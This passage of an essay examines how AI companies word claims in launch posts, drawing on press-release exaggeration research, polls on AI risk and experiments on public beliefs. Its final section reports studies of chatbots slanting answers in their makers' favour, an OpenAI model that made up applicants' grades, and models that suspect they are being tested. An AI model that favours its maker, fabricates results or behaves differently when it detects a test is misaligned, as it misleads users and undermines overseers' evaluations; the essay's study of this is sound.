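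SB 53 limits this retreat into vagueness somewhat, because large developers still have to publish their thresholds and test results. Companies will probably be vaguer in launch posts and interviews, which most people see, while keeping their system cards fairly exact. But they can make their frameworks vaguer too, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives them a reason to, since OpenAI got into trouble over a specific promise. A state that wants specific promises will have to require them, for instance by rejecting any framework that doesn't name the tests, the scores that trigger each safeguard and the person who decides.

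The lawyers' best suggestion is for companies to write down the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it. A company that did this would find many of its overstatements. It would also have a dated record of what it knew if it were later accused of misleading the public.

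## Writing an announcement that does not mislead

Once a company has written down the factual basis for a claim, it has to word the claim as strongly as the evidence supports and no more strongly. Researchers who study press releases call this claim alignment. The best evidence on it comes from health research, where a group at Cardiff University has compared scientific papers with the press releases about them and the resulting news stories. The group wanted to know whether news stories keep careful wording and whether such wording reduces coverage, which an AI company's communications team would also want to know.

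### How much exaggeration starts in the press release

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. One part of the study examined causal claims based only on a correlation. If wine drinkers get more cancer, for example, wine may be the cause, or wine drinkers may differ from other people in some other way. The researchers rated the main claim in each document on a seven-point scale, whose upper levels run from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They counted a release as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than any in the paper.

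By that measure, 33% of the releases were exaggerated. When the release contained an exaggerated causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

The researchers rated 261 stories this way, 92 of them about exaggerated releases. Going by the percentages, roughly 105 stories were exaggerated, and about 75 of those followed an exaggerated release. Accurate releases would not have prevented all 75, because reporters also exaggerate on their own. If every release had been accurate and reporters had still exaggerated at the usual rate of 18%, the total would have fallen from about 105 to about 47.

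That estimate assumes the release causes the exaggeration in the news. An exciting finding might instead tempt the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently, and the study can't rule this out. But reporters short of time take much of their material from releases, so some influence is very likely. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually approve the releases.

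The group has repeated the comparison twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) used 534 releases from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) used 348 newer releases from the original universities. The result for causal claims held up well.

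| Releases | Exaggerated news, if the release was exaggerated | Exaggerated news, if it was not | Share of exaggerated releases that got coverage | Share of other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Journals, 2011 | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| Universities, 2014 and 2015 | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

The result for health advice did not replicate. In 2011, 58% of news stories contained exaggerated advice when the press release did, and 17% when it did not. In the replication, the figures were 49% and 60%, so the link had disappeared. Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add a warning not to eat too much of it. The coders had to count that warning as exaggerated advice because the paper contained no advice.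 Anyone who codes AI announcements will meet the same problem when a launch post includes a warning to check the model's answers and the system card doesn't.

The evidence that exaggeration doesn't help a release get coverage is weaker than the usual summary of the finding suggests. None of the three differences in the table is statistically significant, but all three favor exaggeration. In the two sets of 2011 releases combined, 57 of 95 exaggerated releases got coverage (60%), against 124 of 251 others (49%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if exaggeration made no difference. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. But journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the rest, 34% against 53%. Exaggeration may bring a little more coverage, but a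 press officer can't count on it.

Caveats do not seem to reduce news coverage. For the 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues pooled the 996 journal and university press releases. Only 14% of those with a causal or correlational claim had a caveat about it, such as a warning that the study could not prove cause and effect. Of the releases with such a caveat, 63% got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. The caveats themselves probably did not attract reporters, since press officers may take more care over big stories. News stories contained a caveat 46% of the time when the release had one and 10% when it did not. The researchers warn that reporters might start ignoring caveats if every release had them.

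Reporters also repeat the reasons a press release gives for believing a claim. When a release explained why the evidence supported its causal statement, 48% of stories included such an explanation, compared with 4% when the release did not. If an outside group has replicated an AI company's result, the company should therefore say so in its announcement.

### The randomized trial

Testing whether wording itself changes the news requires varying the wording at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 press releases from nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders. The offices sent in drafts just before release, and the researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups.

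For 64 releases, they suggested changing the headline and main claim to match the evidence. They suggested "may increase" or "is associated with" for a correlation, and "increases" or "can increase" for an experiment. For another 79, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group of 80 got both kinds of suggestion, and the 89 releases in the control group got a harmless synonym swap, such as "drink" for "beverage". The offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Two researchers who did not know which group each release belonged to then coded the 2,257 resulting news stories.

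Adams and colleagues compared the groups as they had randomly assigned them, whatever the offices did with the suggestions (an intention-to-treat analysis). They also compared releases by the wording the offices actually issued (an as-treated analysis).

| Outcome | With and without the suggestion (intention to treat) | With and without the wording (as treated) |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
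| Main claim in the news matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News story has a statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |
| Aligned release gets coverage | 55% and 55% | 60% and 58% |
| Release with a statement about cause and effect gets coverage | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

(The abstract of the paper gives the as-treated coverage of aligned releases as 58% and 60%, but the paper's odds ratio fits the order in the table.)

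The two analyses differ so much because the suggestions changed few releases. Of the 144 releases assigned to alignment, 55 already matched their evidence and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested a new main claim for the other 59, and the offices accepted it for 35. Most releases in the control group also matched their evidence without help. Cautious wording had become more common in the offices' drafts since 2014 and 2015, perhaps because the offices that joined the trial were already changing how they wrote releases. Among releases about correlations, 76% of the final headlines were suitably cautious in the groups with alignment suggestions, compared with 70% in the groups without.

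A six-point difference in the releases can't make a large difference in the news. News headlines about these studies were cautious 56% of the time when the release's headline was cautious, and 23% of the time when it was not. Even if the release caused the whole 33-point gap, the trial should have moved news headlines by only about two points (6% of 33). It found four points, which is compatible with a large effect of wording but also with a much smaller one.

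Only the intention-to-treat comparison supports a causal reading by itself, because releases were assigned to its groups at random. In the as-treated comparison, the careful releases may have differed in other ways, for example by coming from offices that deal with more careful reporters. The causal evidence is thin, because only the result for news headlines was significant, and it came almost entirely from the group with both kinds of suggestion. In that group, 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group with alignment alone. Wording still probably matters, because the association is strong, it has appeared in study after study, and reporters reading the releases are an obvious mechanism for it.

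The trial's identical 55% figures are less reassuring about coverage than they look, because if the groups issued nearly the same wording, they would get nearly the same coverage even if caution put reporters off. The as-treated comparison is more informative. Its margin of error puts coverage of aligned releases between about 49% and 70%, against 58% for the others, so cautious wording could still cause a modest loss of coverage, though not a large one.

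### After the 2014 paper

Press offices may also improve without anyone editing their drafts. The 2014 study attracted wide attention when it came out that December. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, removing references to the year so that the coders would not know which period they were reading. The share of releases that overstated a correlation fell from 28% to 13%.

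The publicity may have caused the fall, but other people were criticizing health news at the time, and press offices change staff. The sample was also small (98 releases), and 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. A similar analysis of the 2011 releases gave 19%. A fall from 19% to 13% would be much less striking than a fall from 28%, so chance probably explains a good part of the change. The figures do show that press officers can write publishable releases with few overstatements.

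Overstatement in the news fell less, from 30% to 20% of stories, and the change was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues calculated the fall they should have expected, assuming that about 70% of stories overstate when the release does and 15% when it does not. The expected rate was about 30% in 2014 (0.7 × 28 + 0.15 × 72) and about 22% in 2015 (0.7 × 13 + 0.15 × 87). So halving the overstatements in releases would cut those in the news by only about a quarter. By the same arithmetic, 15% of the stories about a company's announcements would overstate its results even if the announcements never did.

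### What carries over to AI companies

A researcher can compare a launch post with its system card claim by claim, as the Cardiff group compared press releases with journal articles. But even peer-reviewed papers are an imperfect baseline. Bratton and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers on correlations already made causal claims. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) traced 41 drug and treatment trials from the paper's abstract to the news. When the abstract contained spin, meaning a more favorable account than the results justified, the press release and the news contained it too in 16 of 17 cases. When the abstract contained no spin, only 3 of 24 press releases contained any.

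The company that sells a model also writes its system card, which is not peer reviewed, so a launch post that matches the card exactly may still be wrong. A study that checked launch posts only against system cards would therefore underestimate how much companies exaggerate.

Universities rarely sell the products their press releases describe, but AI companies do, and a study of dietary supplements shows how a commercial interest may affect what gets reported. *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations* (Wang, Gamble and colleagues, 2014) compared how supplement trade groups and other organizations described the same 46 studies. All of the trade groups' responses contained spin, compared with 55% of the press releases and news stories from other organizations. The trade groups were no more likely to hype a result, but 75% of their responses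 unduly played down an unwelcome one, compared with 23% of the others. This is partly because most of the studies had found that the supplement did not work, which gave the industry little to hype. The findings suggest checking how an AI company's announcement treats bad results at least as carefully as how it treats good ones.

A company can also withhold evidence that a university would have to publish. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to approve a drug, it lists its reasons in a letter to the company. FDA researchers compared such letters with the companies' press releases. RAPS, a regulatory affairs association, reports that the releases matched only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters (14%), and 22 of the 150 statements about safety. An AI company has even more control because it usually writes the launch post and the system card at about the same time and can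 leave a bad result out of both, an omission that claim alignment can't correct.

*Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* (Kuriya, Schneid and Bell, 2008) examined 235 research press releases that ten large drug companies issued in 2005 and found that 21% did not make clear where the data came from.

AI companies publish directly to customers as well as through reporters, so more people see the company's own wording, without an editor to tone it down. Cautious wording is less likely to reduce a large developer's news coverage than a university's, because no newspaper will ignore a new model from OpenAI over the words "in our tests" in the headline. The developer may still worry about sales, which the Cardiff studies did not measure. The title of a 2019 paper on the Cardiff group's publication list reports that caveats in science news "communicate caution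 without lowering interest", but this may not hold for sales, because readers of health news aren't choosing between two subscriptions.

A company could measure this itself by randomly showing visitors to its website either an aligned or an unaligned claim, then comparing sign-ups and later cancellations by customers who had expected more. Many companies already test different versions of a web page this way. Such a test would also avoid the main weakness of the Cardiff trial, because nobody could reject the assigned wording.

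### A study of AI launch posts

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to rate the strength of claims in AI launch posts against the matching system cards. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, an earlier essay by Chan, answers its title question with "Of course not", but argues from examples. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares system cards with one another.

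The most relevant study of launch posts, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Most of these benchmarks (63%) were each used by only one developer, so they could not help a reader compare companies. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a coding test, but only 54% of the announcements presented it that way. Some called it a test of "reasoning", and xAI changed its label from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". The study left out model cards, so it can't show whether the posts claimed more than the evidence supported.

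Medical devices provide the closest model for a comparison. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with the public summaries of their FDA clearances. For 12.6% of the devices, the marketing and the clearance were inconsistent about AI, and another 6.7% were debatable. But most AI capability statements are a matter of degree, unlike the mostly yes-or-no question of whether a device contains cleared AI.

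A study of launch posts could cover a year of announcements from companies that also publish system cards. Coders would list each claim a post makes about the model's abilities or dangers, find the passage in the system card that best matches it, and answer five questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where does the claim appear? | Headline, text, chart, table or video |
| What is it about? | Usefulness or danger |
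| How does it compare with the card? | Weaker, equal, stronger, or no matching passage |
| Which parts of a testable claim does it give? | System, task, conditions, measure, comparison, date |
| What limit stands beside it? | A named limit, a general disclaimer or none |

Coders need to check tables and scores for claims, as well as sentences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes six model cards from one publisher, all with the same kind of evidence that a smaller version of a model was as good as the original. Three stated the claim in words, two only put the scores side by side, and one made the claim only in a table cell. A coder who read only the text would have missed the claim in half of the cards.

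"Weaker" has to be an option because understatement is common. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) used the Cardiff ratings to sort 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts. The press release made the stronger claim in 144 pairs and the weaker claim in 113, and the two matched in 406. Understating an AI model's usefulness may be harmless, but understating its danger can lead to the release of a risky model.

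Coders should also start from each card, as the FDA researchers did, by listing its unfavorable findings and counting how many appear in the post. Because the cards are long, most findings will be missing from the post for innocent reasons. Coders should therefore measure the difference between the share of favorable findings that appear in the post and the share of unfavorable ones.

Counting strong words works badly, though it would take less effort. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) scored 61 press releases about a brain disease found in football players by averaging points for words such as "cause", "suggest" and "associated". By their measure, 39 of the releases used stronger language than the papers' abstracts. But the release with the worst score contained only one of the listed words, and "increase"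 earned full points whatever it referred to.

A language model could find the matching passages, but people should make the judgments. The only coders for *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, were its author and several language models. The study acknowledges that agreement among the models shows the procedure is repeatable, not that its results are valid. Two people should code each claim separately, with company names removed, since most people who know the field have a favorite lab.

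About 200 claims would be enough for a first result. If 30% of them were stronger than the card, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. But claims in the same post tend to resemble each other. With ten claims per post and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 200 would give only as much precision as about 105 independent claims, and the margin would grow to about 9 points. That is still enough to distinguish a company that exaggerates one claim in three from one that exaggerates one in ten.

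### Drafting the claim

Suppose a company has tested an invented model, Marlow 2, on 200 bookkeeping tasks, in which it has to match a small business's invoices to its bank payments. The model gets a spreadsheet program and three tries at each task. It succeeds at least once on 182 tasks (91%), and on the first try on 148 (74%). Accountants, who get one try, succeed on 170 (85%). In 20 of its first-try failures, the model reports that everything matches when it does not. It takes three minutes a task, and the accountants take 40. The marketing team drafts this:

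> Marlow 2 can handle your bookkeeping with 91% accuracy, outperforming professional accountants.

The 91% is a real result, but the sentence is false in every way that matters to a customer. The company could publish this instead:

> In October 2026, we tested Marlow 2 on 200 tasks that involved matching a small business's invoices to its bank payments. It got 74% right on the first try, compared with 85% for accountants, but took three minutes a task instead of 40. In 20 of the 200 tasks, it wrongly reported that everything matched, so a person should check its work. The model had a spreadsheet program, and all the records were in English. We have not tested it on payroll, taxes or larger companies.

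The new version names the conditions, including the task, the tools and the number of tries. When the model and the accountants each get one try, the comparison reverses. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly advise people who cite academic tests to say which model was tested, how it was configured and how much effort went into getting its best performance.

The verb now matches the evidence too, because "can handle" has become "got 74% right". Research on health headlines suggests that "can" is a stronger word than writers may realize. Bratton and colleagues explain that readers consistently ranked "can cause" as stronger than phrases such as "may cause" and "is linked to", but did not consistently rank those weaker phrases against each other. So the choice between a cautious phrase and a confident one matters much more than the choice between "may" and "might", and a number is usually better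 than any of these phrases.

| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One success, after an unknown number of tries | "In one run, the model built a working app" | "The model can build apps" |
| A success rate on a named test | "It completed 74% of these tasks" | "It handles this work" |
| Users' opinions of their own speed | "Users said they worked faster" | "It makes users faster" |
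| Thirty failed attempts at one attack | "It did not succeed in 30 attempts" | "It cannot carry out cyberattacks" |
| A sound trial in which novices did much better with the model | "It helped novices do this" | "It may offer some limited help" |

In the last row, the weak wording is the misleading one. Claim alignment doesn't require adding "may" to every claim. The Cardiff researchers kept strong causal claims when an experiment supported them, and a company with good evidence of a danger should state the danger just as plainly.

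The main limit is beside the score because separate caveats often get lost. In the Cardiff trial, only 20% of news stories included a statement about cause and effect even when the release had one. A claim therefore has to be fair without its caveat, and the most important limit belongs in the sentence people are likely to copy. For Marlow 2, that limit is the false all-clear, because a bookkeeper can't deal with an error without knowing about it.

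The limit also has to be specific. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) codes statements about what a result does not show separately from phrases such as "in the evaluated settings", which narrow a claim without naming the settings. The commercial equivalent, "results may vary", protects the company a little without informing the customer. A list of twenty limits is not much better, because the reader can't tell which one matters.

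An announcement should say what the company did not test, so that readers don't make their own assumptions about it. It can't list everything, so it should name the untested uses that customers are most likely to assume will work, such as payroll and taxes for a bookkeeping program. For dangerous abilities, the announcement needs only the result and the main gap in testing, and the system card can give the details that reporting standards such as STREAM call for.

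The honest version includes a selling point that the first draft left out, speed, though a marketing team will still object that no rival would admit to doing worse than accountants. It also lets customers work out what the product is worth to them. If checking takes ten minutes and an accountant redoes the failed 26% from scratch, the average task takes 3 + 10 + (0.26 × 40), or about 23 minutes instead of 40. A customer who believed the 91% might skip the checking and not find the mistakes until the end of the year.

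Someone from the team that ran the test should approve the final text, including the headline, the social media posts and the notes for executives' interviews, and should have the power to block a claim. Press offices in the Cardiff trial accepted 60% of the suggested changes to main claims but only 41% of those to headlines, so a reviewer who can only advise will often fail to get the headline changed, and that is the part most people read.

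### Correcting it

The date in the announcement tells readers which version of the model the company tested, and gives later corrections something to refer to. Suppose that in December the company finds that it had marked eight of Marlow 2's wrong answers as right, so the first-try score was 140 out of 200. It could add this at the top of the post:

> Correction, December 3, 2026: We reported that Marlow 2 got 74% of the tasks right on the first try. The correct figure is 70%. We had marked eight wrong answers as right.

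If a later update changes the model's score, the company should add the new result with its own date and leave the old one in place, so that anyone who has quoted the old figure can see what changed. *Silent Revision* goes further, with a public policy on errors, numbered versions of its data, and an exact quotation to support every claim about a named company. An AI company could do the same for its launch posts with very little effort.

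The company also has to issue the correction through every channel that carried the claim. It should post the correction on the same social media accounts and send it to the reporters who received the original announcement and the customers who got it by email. If an executive gave the figure in an interview, the company should ask the outlet to correct it. If the 74% appeared in a video, a new line in the system card will not reach the people who watched it.

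## Estimating the effect on what the public believes about risk

A company can correct a false claim without changing the beliefs the claim created. Those beliefs are hard to trace to the company, because people also hear about AI from films, politicians and colleagues, and many use it themselves.

### Comparing people who saw a claim with people who did not

To estimate the effect of a company's statement, researchers have to compare people who saw it with otherwise similar people who did not. Comparing readers of a warning about AI with everyone else can overstate its effect, because people who read such warnings are usually interested in AI already. Suppose 60% of readers are worried about AI, against 45% of everyone else. If 57% of the readers were worried beforehand, the warning added only three points, rather than the 15 that the comparison suggests. Researchers can avoid this problem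 by deciding at random who reads the warning.

Surveying the same people before and after an event gives weaker evidence of its effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people at a Harvard event. These people had chosen to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted.

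Polls can't isolate the effect of a statement, and they can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a warning raises the share of worried people by 8 points among those who see it, and a fifth of adults see it. The national figure then rises by 1.6 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a typical good poll, which AP-NORC ran in late September with 2,140 adults and a margin of error of 2.9 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2), so more than half of all adults would have to see the warning before the change exceeded that margin.

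Some journalists conclude from polls that AI leaders' warnings have changed what the public believes. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes a Politico poll to show that most Americans are "buying" the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is more careful, and says only that a poll came "in the wake of" such warnings. The poll supports that claim about timing but can't show that the warnings changed anyone's beliefs.

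### What people tell pollsters

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The answer options affect the result considerably. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 63%, but 16% of respondents had chosen "not sure". If those respondents had split like the rest, Pew's figure would have been 75%. So opinion may have softened between February and September, or the two questions may not be comparable.

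Small changes in a question's wording can also be mistaken for changes in public opinion. In a poll of May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 69% of independents thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question and got 59%. The different wording, or chance, is a more likely explanation for the drop than a sudden loss of worry.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% called extinction from AI likely, and only 6% named AI among their top two issues.

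The two results are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Someone who shared Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster would presumably tell Quinnipiac they were concerned and tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was not likely. A headline could make the public look frightened by citing only the 73%, or indifferent by citing only the 6%.

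One finding does survive changes of wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited people at random. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% took, and found 52% more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and found 55% expecting harm and 34% good. All five surveys had more negative answers than positive ones. Roser left out polls of panels that anyone can join, since one of these had found 20% of young Americans calling the Holocaust a myth when a random sample gave 3%. (YouGov's panel is also open to volunteers, though it weights the results.)

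In Pew's surveys, people worried about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Companies issued many warnings in those years, but AI also improved greatly and became part of people's jobs, so none of this evidence shows where the worry comes from.

Two comparisons suggest that company warnings are not the main cause. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear the same executives, so politics must explain much of the difference, perhaps by affecting whose warnings people listen to. Opinion also varies by country. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative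 ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, although people in most of these countries use products from the same few companies.

Quinnipiac's March and September polls asked whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life, which gives a rough check on whether events between them changed opinion. In those months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and several AI leaders called for a slowdown. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%. If those events had greatly changed general opinion, this share should have moved too, unless something else canceled the effect. But people could have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer about daily life.

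### Distrusted companies and trusted chatbots

Americans don't much trust the people who make these statements. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Trust is highest among Republicans, but Gallup (2026) found that it had fallen among them from 41% to 35% in a year. In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought that companies promote AI to gain power and replace workers.

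That makes it less plausible that people believe the leaders' warnings, but it doesn't rule it out. People may believe someone they distrust when he appears to speak against his own interest. The warnings may also have caused the distrust, since an executive who says his product might kill everyone and keeps building it invites suspicion.

Surveys can't easily show what causes people's beliefs about AI risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down. Even a strong association wouldn't establish the cause, because a dislike of big technology companies could lead someone to distrust them, fear their products and want them regulated.

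Trust in the product is higher. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 63% to 70% of people at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of a model's answers on health, law, elections, climate change and public services. It also found that 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. Many of them would probably have chosen the middle option on Pew's question.

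It is reasonable to trust a source "at least somewhat" if it is usually right, so these answers don't show that people overestimate the models. Showing that requires survey questions with known answers, which most comparisons of the public with specialists lack. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked both groups about AI's benefits and risks, consciousness, art and copyright, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked whether AI could have experiences. When the two groups disagree on such questions, we can't tell which is mistaken.

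Many people may have underestimated AI's progress. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. But people don't remember their old expectations very accurately.

A pollster could do better by describing the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and asking how many out of 100 the best model completed acceptably. The correct answer in November 2026 was about 41, so the responses would show whether people overestimate or underestimate the model. The survey would need to cover several tasks, because the same person may underestimate a model's ability to prove new theorems and overestimate its ability to count coffee mugs.

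### Experiments with claims about AI

Randomized experiments give the best evidence, though most test news articles or invented texts instead of real company statements. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 815 people in the United States who had read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons.

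The human-like wording made little or no difference. The warnings changed readers' views substantially on a set of topics that included losing control of AI, whether safety testing works and AI's overall effect on society. Readers answered right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted a week.

This is mildly reassuring about words such as "reasoning", whose double meaning worries LaCroix and colleagues. But Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. They didn't ask what current models can do, which is what a misleading launch post misstates. They also acknowledge that people meet this language constantly and that small effects could add up.

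The overall way a company presents a model may affect people's beliefs more than a change of wording does. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one presenting models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. When a company markets a chatbot as a friend, some customers will probably take the description literally.

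Researchers also need to check that they are measuring beliefs about AI rather than reactions to an article. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), readers rated positive and negative articles about factory robots very differently. This shows that they noticed the slant. It doesn't show whether they then thought the robots were more dangerous, because a reader can find an article alarming without believing it.

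Experts' beliefs may be harder to change than the public's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts read one of four passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story, and found no significant change in their beliefs. The whole survey included 111 experts, so each group had at most about 28 people and the study could have detected only a large effect.

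The most useful experiment for judging company statements would attribute the same warning to a company, a university or a government agency. It would need a large sample. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, about 300 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a point. If the source changes the effect by only a tenth of a point, each group needs about 1,900 people for the same chance of detecting it.

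### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of extinction suits the companies because it draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

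The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. An effect of 0.25 is what one would see if a quarter of the readers moved up one step and everyone else stayed put. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. (The researchers had registered 69, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives.)

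If existential headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The clearest sign of this came in the second study, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third study, it rose by 0.11. The reported p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Other ratings of present harms rose slightly or did not clearly change. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

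This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, but it is not a complete test. Someone can rate two dangers highly at once, while attention and money are limited. Asking people to divide $100 between the two problems would test the critics' claim more directly. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning, and the dose was artificial, since few people read five alarming headlines in a row and nothing else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result leaves open whether such warnings distract institutions, funders and regulators. (Their use of company claims is a matter for the study of policy.)

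### Chatbots that discuss their makers

People can now ask a chatbot about an AI company instead of reading its launch post or a newspaper, and the answers can influence them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries at the top of the page changed readers' attitudes more than summaries elsewhere, but position did not significantly affect what readers intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries about harm were more persuasive, and according to the paper, this could also help exaggerated claims of risk.

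A chatbot may be biased about the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Other models scored how favorable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

A simple average would be misleading because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favorable about everything. Suppose company A's models score 50 out of 100 for favorability on A's bad news and 45 on other companies' bad news, a gap of 5 points. Other companies' models score 42 on A's news and 45 on the rest, which suggests that A's news should score 3 points lower than the rest. A's models are therefore too favorable to A by about 8 points (5 plus 3), or 0.08 on the study's scale.

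| Company | Partiality toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

There is very strong evidence of partiality for the top four companies and no evidence for the other three. The effects are modest, at about 0.6 of a point for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI on the scorers' scale of 1 to 5. Nobody would notice 0.14 in a single conversation, but millions of people use a model, and its slant is the same for all of them.

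Most of the stories are about scandals in general, but some are about what a model can do. According to one blog post, an OpenAI model had made up grades for applicants to medical residencies. When a user asked how to respond, GPT-5.5 advised against making it "an OpenAI scandal". Finke and Casper chose this example because the answer was unusually favorable to OpenAI, so it shows the bias at its worst.

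It is unclear why some models favor the company that made them. A company might train its model to protect its reputation, the model might pick up a friendly view from text that employees wrote, or the tendency might develop without either. At all four companies whose models showed this partiality, the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models detect tests more often. At least 23 answers from Claude models included some suspicion of a test, typically when a story was too recent to be in the model's training data.

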